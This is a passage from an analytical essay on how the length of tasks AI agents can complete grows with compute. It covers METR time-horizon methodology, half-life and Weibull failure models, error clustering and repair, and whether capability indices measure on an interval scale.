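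This effect can't explain why the runs were so short, because the researchers count a run as failed after its first error. It matters more in real work, where an early mistake may not ruin the task unless it leads to others. From annotated failures on three more realistic benchmarks, the researchers estimate that 20%, 33% and 48% of failures involved a similar effect.

A few lines of code would do the adding task perfectly, so success on it is weak evidence of the value of longer runs. *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry and mathematics, is less artificial. Frontier models could handle each step individually, but GPT-5.2, the best of them when LongCoT was released, solved only 9.8% of the problems.

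### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a skilled person would need to do the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

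Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day would complete a one-day task half the time and a two-day task a quarter of the time.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered within the margin of error.

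Newer models fit less well. The table uses values from METR's data file, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
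| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six 80% horizons are shorter than predicted. The gap is largest for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, not the predicted third.

Some of that gap comes from METR's method, which fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rates and reads both horizons off the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve assumes agents almost never fail very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Replacing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and raised the 80% horizon to over 2 hours, about a quarter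 of the 50% horizon.

The raw results support the same conclusion. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. A logistic curve through its published horizons of 70 minutes and 12 hours gives 81–91% for tasks of that length, while a 12-hour half-life gives 94–98%. The two horizons are therefore weaker evidence against a constant failure rate than they seem. It is more persuasive that all six models deviate from a constant failure rate in the same direction.

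### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks?

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows for this:

chance of success = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower risk overall, but κ didn't vary with model size. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the risk probably isn't constant. He also warned that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that the data can't show which is right.

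The apparent fall could instead come from averaging over easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Across the whole set, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15, even though its risk of failure is constant within every task. The average risk falls because most early failures are on hard tasks, which leaves mainly easy tasks among those the agent has not yet failed.

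Tasks do differ this much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. If every attempt had been a coin flip, six attempts would have all given the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, but success rates across different tasks can't. Which explanation is right affects the returns to compute. If the tasks merely differ and more compute cuts the risk on each by 30%, both horizons grow 1.4-fold, as in the simple formula. If the risk falls as each task goes on, with a κ of 0.6, the same cut lets agents complete tasks 1.8 times as long, because the last hours of a long task add little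 risk.

### Errors that come in clusters

The compounding formula also assumes that errors are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since they produce more failed edits.

When errors cluster, the formula can understate or overstate how long a task a model can complete. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps and the errors are independent, 37% of hundred-step runs have no errors. If the errors come in bursts of ten, about 90% of runs have none, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. But if accuracy is measured on a short test and falls on later steps, as in the adding task, the formula overstates the length of task the model can complete.

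*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that average success across ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, then was 52% on very long ones. It attributes the steep early drop to agents persisting in their errors, but the longer tasks may simply have been harder. Steadily compounding errors would also have made success keep falling on the very long tasks.

The clustering of errors affects the returns to compute only if adding compute changes how much errors cluster. In the adding task, larger models remained more likely to make errors after seeing their own earlier ones, so this weakness limits what increasing model size alone can achieve.

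### Repairing mistakes

An agent that can repair its mistakes needn't get every step right. If it makes an error on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of those errors, the length it completes half the time is about

N = 0.69 / (e × (1 − r))

With an error rate of 1%, repairing 90% of errors raises N from 69 steps to about 690. But if more compute lowers only e, each tenfold increase in compute still multiplies task length by 1.4. If the share of errors left unrepaired also falls by 30%, the factor rises to 2. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some reason to expect that share to fall, because it attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

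Repairs are already common in successful runs. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), between 39% and 44% of the successes that researchers classified by hand involved an error that the agent noticed and fixed. But in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents never recovered in 69.5% of the runs with a mistake. If agents repair about 30% of mistakes, they can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as they could without repairs, which is about the gain the formula gives for a tenfold increase in compute.

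Agents have trouble repairing errors that produce no warning. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled with ones that gave no signal. Among the computer-use failures in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the median error became evident 17 steps after its cause. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work that depends on the error.

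The remaining errors may also get harder to repair as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. If that pattern holds for current agents, the repair rate could fall with scale, and each tenfold increase would lengthen tasks by less than 1.4-fold.

### Missing ideas

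Models fail some tasks because they never find the right approach. *Locating Hidden Failures* attributes 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning, and 24% to faulty actions. Long tasks may need more ideas as well as more steps. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

Suppose a model lacks the necessary idea on a third of tasks, whatever their length. To succeed on half of all tasks, it must complete 75% of the others. At 99% accuracy per step, that limits it to tasks of 29 steps instead of 69. With each tenfold increase in compute, more reliable steps would still make the tasks it can complete 1.4 times as long. If the model lacks the idea more often on longer tasks, this growth will be slower, and the 50% horizon cannot pass the length at which the model lacks the idea on half the tasks,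 however reliable each step becomes.

Compute could also raise returns by helping to find the missing ideas. In this example, finding all of them would bring the model back up from 29 steps to 69, a gain that would otherwise require about 300 times the compute.

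## How fast does the length of tasks AI can finish grow as compute grows?

If errors per step fall only as fast as the loss, each tenfold increase in compute makes the tasks an AI can finish about 1.4 times as long. Measured time horizons have grown much faster than that. Estimating how much faster requires the yearly growth in horizons, which METR measures, and the yearly growth in effective compute, which is far less certain.

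### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

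The current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid human times for 29% of them and uses an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

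Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

By this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio for the models of the time.

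The fit doesn't use release dates. METR adds them afterwards, when it plots the horizons, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

### The trend and its weak end

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Time Horizon 1.1 puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. The doubling time seems to have shortened in steps. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

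The newest points are the least reliable. The chart ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 17.4 hours, and METR warned then that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit are also very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks, whose human completion times are often guesses, and to the best models now completing nearly all the other tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

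Errors in the human times used to measure task length affect the estimated growth rate less than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with uncertain human times in place of exact ones. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Returns to compute depend on the ratio between one model's horizon and another's, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect them. But if METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people, long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth is faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

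Growth could also be slower on ordinary work than on METR's self-contained tasks. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. He compares these figures with METR-style horizons that he and others extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

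Part of that gap may come from whose completion times researchers use. When Kwa and colleagues gave METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same AI would have a much shorter horizon measured against the maintainers' times. A constant gap of any size wouldn't affect returns to compute, but slower growth would. Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. But that period is short, and he is comparing the growth with a projection. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

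### From years to compute

To convert the yearly trend, divide the doublings per year by the orders of magnitude of effective compute added per year. Equivalently,

growth per tenfold increase = (growth per year)^(1 / orders of magnitude per year)

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, then sevenfold yearly growth in task length works out to about sixfold growth per tenfold increase in effective compute (7^(1/1.08) ≈ 6). The twelvefold figure is an older estimate that combines fourfold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in efficiency. Newer estimates are higher, which means task length grows less than sixfold per tenfold increase.

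| Yearly growth in effective compute | Horizon growth per tenfold increase, if horizons double every 7 months | The same, if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (physical compute only) | 5.5 | 16 |
| 12-fold (4 × 3) | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 30-fold (5 × 6, using Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency) | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 50-fold (5 × 10, using Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Recent horizons have therefore grown about three- to sixfold per tenfold increase in effective compute, and the lower half of that range is more likely if the newer estimates are right. Ho's uncertainty about efficiency growth widens the range. Horizons would grow sevenfold per tenfold increase in effective compute if efficiency grew twofold a year, and 2.3-fold if it grew fiftyfold a year. A 10% error in the doubling time matters much less, and would change a sixfold estimate to between 5- and 7.5-fold.

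The conversion attributes all of the growth in task length to training compute and better methods. Newer agents also use more inference compute on each task, and the conversion counts any gains from that as returns to training.

### Horizons within a model family

A more direct test compares models that differ in compute but not in method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured some of the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

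On a log-log graph, horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute across about four orders of magnitude, and one slope fitted both families fairly well. The slope was 0.454, which means horizons grew about 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that also holds for the newest models, efficiency must have improved about 14-fold a year for horizons to grow sevenfold a year. That is a little above Ho's best guess and well within his range.

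The line bent slightly downward at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. When the researchers corrected for this, a straight line fitted better than before, but a curve with shrinking returns still fitted best. They call the evidence for shrinking returns weak. The evidence for constant returns isn't strong either, because it comes from two families of small and medium-sized models that predate reasoning models.

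The return looks larger if one counts all of a developer's research compute, including compute used for experiments. At OpenAI, horizons grew roughly tenfold for each tenfold increase in total research compute from 2018 to 2025. This is compatible with the 2.8-fold figure, because experiments also produce better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, where experimental compute drives those improvements, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of horizons. They estimate that the growth rate of horizons would fall by about 45% if human researchers also contribute and their number keeps growing as before.

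The forecasts are therefore sensitive to spending. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the seven-month doubling trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If returns to compute shrink as in the curved fit, the delay for even a one-week horizon would grow from two years to seven.

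### What fills the gap

Under the compounding formula, doubling the length of tasks AI can finish takes 90 times the compute. At the measured rates, it takes between 2.4 and 4 times the compute. Errors in estimating compute can't account for the difference. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied task length by 1.4, as the formula implies, effective compute would have to grow about 300,000-fold a year for task length to grow sevenfold.

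If each tenfold increase in compute also cuts the share of errors that an agent fails to repair by 30%, the return in the formula rises from 1.4 to about 2. If the risk of failure also declines as a task goes on, with a κ of 0.6 in Hamilton's curve, the return reaches 3.3. A return of about three therefore doesn't require a dramatic change in how models learn, though the evidence for both assumptions is mixed.

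A return of six is harder to reach this way. Errors per step may fall faster than the loss, because reinforcement learning trains models to finish tasks rather than to predict text. Tools also help, because an agent that runs its code can find mistakes it would otherwise have to avoid making.

When a model must answer immediately, without written reasoning, the length of problem it can solve doubles only about once a year. Effective compute grows 12- to 50-fold a year, so this length grows 1.5- to 1.9-fold per tenfold increase in compute, not far above the 1.4-fold from per-step error. The comparison with METR's horizons is imperfect, because problems that a model can answer at once are very different from a day of programming. Still, it suggests that much of the extra growth in METR's horizons comes from models getting better at working through a problem in writing and having more room to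 do so.

### Could each doubling need less compute than the last?

The AI Futures Project argues that the length of tasks AI can finish will grow faster than exponentially. One reason is that each doubling may require fewer new skills than the last. To go from one-hour to two-hour tasks, an agent might have to learn to plan, keep notes and test its work. An agent that can already manage a one-year project has most of the skills it needs for a two-year project.

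The other reason is that a capable enough AI could have an infinite time horizon. If it beats people at tasks of every length, there may be no length at which its success rate drops to 50%. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes 10% less than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4 orders of magnitude (0.4 / 0.1). The table compares this with a constant 0.4 per doubling, starting from a horizon of 10 hours.

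| Effective compute, relative to the start | Horizon, constant doublings | Horizon, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 | 57 hours | 66 hours |
| 100 | 320 hours | 960 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,800 hours | 91,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | no limit |

After one tenfold increase in compute, the two horizons are too close to distinguish using METR's tasks. After three tenfold increases, one horizon is about a working year and the other is longer than a career.

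The argument about limits is sound within its scope, but it doesn't establish a date, and human-level ability isn't enough for it to apply. On METR's tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of the 558 timed human attempts succeeded, so an AI that only matched those professionals would still have a finite horizon. For the argument to apply, an AI would have to surpass them by a good margin on long tasks and find the ideas those tasks require.

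The argument about skills is easier to check. If longer tasks required fewer and fewer new skills, each doubling of the time they take humans would add less difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent can progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with little extra ability. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty up to the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours, so the predicted flattening hasn't clearly begun. But the flat range shows that difficulty can stay nearly constant as tasks get longer, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line.

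Fits to the trend over time don't establish how task length grows with compute. METR compared three curves on models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI later tested eight curves on the logarithm of the horizon. Two straight lines predicted best, which amounts to one exponential followed by a steeper one, but curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well. Both tests track growth by date, so a faster trend could mean only that effective compute was growing faster.

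Forecasts have been both too high and too low. *AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. Greenblatt thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour 50% horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, even though several training runs by then were much larger than GPT-4's. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February.

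The estimated time horizon doubled every two and a half months over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, but this rate is too uncertain to confirm that growth accelerated. If we treat GPT-5's horizon as exact, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 gives doubling times from five weeks to five months, and five months would be slower than the trend since 2023.

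## Is there a scale on which equal gains in capability are really equal?

Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the length of the tasks recent models can finish by about three to six. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about nine points on Epoch AI's index. Progress looks explosive when measured by task length and steady when measured by the index, though both measures summarize much the same history. To choose between them, we need to know on which scale, if either, equal steps are equal gains in capability.

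### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has equal units, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished these scales by which changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his scheme to AI.

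| Scale | Permitted changes to the numbers | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Which model is better |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Also whether one gain is larger than another, and how many times larger |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also how many times as capable one model is as another |

To say that returns are constant, we have to compare two gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Suppose three models score 100, 110 and 120, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The gains are equal, so returns are constant. If we square the scores, the gains are 2,100 and 2,300, so returns are growing. If we take base-10 logarithms, the gains are 0.041 and 0.038, so returns are shrinking. The models stay in the same order each time, so if the scores measure only order, all three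 descriptions are equally good.

### The same models on two curves

When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points on it roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. A doubling also matches a gain of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The table applies both rates to five invented models.

| Model | Index score | Share of METR's tasks completed | Time horizon | Gain in horizon |
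|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| B | 135 | 46% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| C | 140 | 52% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| D | 145 | 58% | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| E | 150 | 64% | 160 minutes | 80 minutes |

The index and the share of tasks completed rise linearly, while the horizon rises exponentially. These measures are consistent because METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Each agent attempts every task, so the number it completes almost determines its horizon.

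### Where the index gets its intervals

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither curve has real intervals. On the index, the intervals come from the link function, which converts the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. Epoch AI uses a logistic function, which treats the steps from 27% to 50%, 50% to 73%, and 73% to 88% as equal. With a straight line, those steps would be 23, 23 and 15 points. Lewis notes that the two functions fit the data about equally well in Epoch AI's own comparison, where one explained 86% of the variation in scores and the other 87%.

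He considers the choice of curve fairly minor, because replacing the index scores with ranks gives a similar chart. He is more concerned that the index assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. A rise from 27% to 50% must represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, on both chess puzzles and science questions. Without that assumption, the method gives a ranking but not the size of the gaps.

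Measurement specialists have noticed the same weakness. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* gives a score from this type of model as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. But *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites arguments, dating back to 1975, that any order-preserving transformation of the ability scores gives an equally valid model. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores if they miss different questions. The units are therefore equal only if the assumed formula is true, which a good fit doesn't establish.

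If someone built a set of benchmarks with identical slopes, one unit of ability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, so ability would be on an interval scale. Lewis replies that this scale would still measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not be proportional to what people care about. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a math test and another gets 4, their odds differ by a factor of 2.25, but hardly anyone would call the first student 2.25 times as good at math.

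### Are horizons exponential because of the people?

Lizka Vaintrob, who raised similar objections to benchmark scores in *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, is more comfortable with the time horizon because it has a natural unit, the minute. Lewis argues that minutes aren't equal units of ability either, because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A steady rise in an AI's ability would then produce an exponential rise in its time horizon.

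He cites research on humans in which completion times vary by multiples, with a less able person taking some constant factor longer. In METR's data, different people's times on the same task vary in roughly this way. If he is right, a task's length depends on who does it, and a "two-hour" task might take abler people one hour. Measuring with abler people would then shorten every horizon by about the same factor, without changing the growth rate.

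Lewis also points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. He admits that the example is partly unfair, because the newer estimate is very uncertain and the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress on the 80% horizon. But any exponential has this property, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes 8.2.

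This is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of intelligence, but it doesn't show that logarithms are the right units. Lewis accepts that someone could insist on time as the true measure. They would then have to say that a child who goes from times tables to a math PhD also improves by many orders of magnitude.

### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Unlike the overall shape of a curve, a sudden bend is hard to remove by changing the scale. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by 16 afterwards. Squaring the scores or taking logarithms multiplies both slopes at the bend by the same number, so the later slope is still twice the earlier one. A new scale can remove the bend only if it has a bend of its own at the same level of capability. (If progress sped up gradually, a smooth change of scale could straighten it, and the data don't rule that out.)

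Lewis thinks both the index and the time horizon may contain such a bend. Most of the many benchmarks released since 2024 test math, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. "General capability", as the index measures it, may therefore have shifted towards those models' strengths just as they arrived. Lewis also finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate similar models more sharply. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without a statistical correction that shrinks the slopes.

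METR's tasks come mainly from two collections, one of very short software actions and one of longer tasks. Horizons start growing faster when models complete about 25% of all the tasks, which is roughly where the short collection ends. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because errors compound. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore look like a speed-up when models reach the longer tasks.

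The explanation also fits WeirdML, which showed no speed-up and is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope. The math index did show a speed-up, and its only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Slopes may be steeper on newer benchmarks because those benchmarks are better at separating models, which the index is designed to correct for. Older benchmarks could also have low slopes because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. He picked 2024 as the dividing line, looked up some release dates himself, and didn't refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone.

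For time horizons, Lewis's idea gets some separate support from the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, because steady progress would carry agents through that range quickly. But the best horizon was already about an hour in early 2025 and kept doubling quickly up to 12 hours, so the flat range can't explain the whole speed-up. Lewis's argument mainly undermines the claim that capability in general sped up, and it casts little doubt on the faster progress in math and coding.

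### What Epoch AI, METR and commenters say

According to Lewis, Epoch AI maintains that its index is linear in capability, or at least in "impressiveness", though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. One of Epoch's own results fits this poorly. On Ho and colleagues' scores, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the jump feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the scores of older models. Lewis thinks there was never a good reason to expect the index's intervals to match people's impressions.

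METR has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly clean software tasks doesn't translate directly to other work. Lewis replies that people who accept such warnings often still conclude that "AI is on an exponential", treating the horizon as proportional to capability.

A commenter on *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that gas and electrical-conductivity thermometers give different scales, which agree only at the points where people calibrate them to match. One could also argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is as big a change as going from 100 to 1,000. The comparison with temperature supports Lewis's argument as much as it weakens it, because physicists had a theory of heat to help them settle on a scale, and AI researchers have no equivalent theory of capability.

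A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *General capability* objected that the line becomes straight once you take the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis answered that this is a sensible way to draw the graph, but leaves open whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Another commenter doubted that the exact shape matters for most purposes if every relevant measure is improving. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI will get better, but a forecaster who relies on equal gains needs to know the shape.

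### Gaps that close and gaps that grow

The choice of measure also affects whether developers with more compute stay ahead. Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If P(C) is performance at compute C, and the developers multiply their compute each year by b and by a smaller number a, the gap after t years is

gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

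If performance has a ceiling, as it does on every benchmark scored as a percentage, both developers approach it and the gap eventually closes. If performance P has no ceiling and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose first that P is log C, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. The gap is then t × (log b − log a), which grows every year. If P is instead log log C, the gap stays at log(log b / log a). Log log C grows so slowly that going from 10^24 to 10^48 operations adds only as much as going from 10^12 to 10^24. Returns can therefore shrink a great deal without the gap closing.

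Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code after every few hours' worth of work and wants it to be right more often. The other wants the agent to complete longer tasks at a tolerable error rate. The table uses constants from their paper, including a seven-month doubling time for horizons. Both AI developers in the table start at GPT-4's level in 2023 and benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only the large one also triples its spending each year.

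| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, large budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 50% horizon, large budget | 50% horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

After five years, both engineers have good reason to pay for the better model. After ten, the better model gives the first engineer only about three more percentage points, while the second can delegate tasks 200 times as long. This example is not a forecast, but it illustrates how the gap between the same models can shrink for one user and grow for another.

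Many measures with a ceiling have a closely related measure without one. For accuracy, it is the number of nines (two for 99%, three for 99.9%). The theorems also don't cover cases where a contract goes to whichever model is best, so that even a tiny lead can be worth a lot. We can therefore use the theorems to work out what happens to a gap only after someone has decided which measure matters.

### Effective compute is an uncertain unit too

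Physical compute is a ratio scale, but effective compute depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because it increases with scale, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold.

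The measured gain per tenfold increase in effective compute depends on which architecture is used as the reference. If physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows by 0.83 orders of magnitude a year with LSTMs as the reference and by 0.61 with ordinary transformers. If the models gained 10 index points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute would add 12 points with the LSTM reference and 16 with the transformer reference.

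Estimates of past efficiency gains vary for similar reasons. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but less than 100-fold at small scales. The trend among notable models had reached the larger scale by 2023. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements doesn't give a reliable total either, because the improvements overlap. In one of the team's experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

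Plotting capability against effective compute is also circular. A model's effective compute is the amount the reference method would need to match it, so the graph is just the reference method's own curve. For recent models, that curve extends far beyond any real training run. At 9 index points per tenfold increase in compute, making up GPT-5's 24-point lead over GPT-4 with GPT-4's methods would take about 460 times GPT-4's compute, or 10^28 operations. Nobody has trained a model that way at that scale, and the estimate itself assumes constant returns.

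Researchers can avoid this extrapolation by measuring how much less compute later models need to match an older one. But matching an older model can be easier than advancing the frontier, since a later model can learn from a stronger model's outputs. The compute savings could also differ at the frontier if a method's advantage depends on scale.

### Claims that don't depend on the scale

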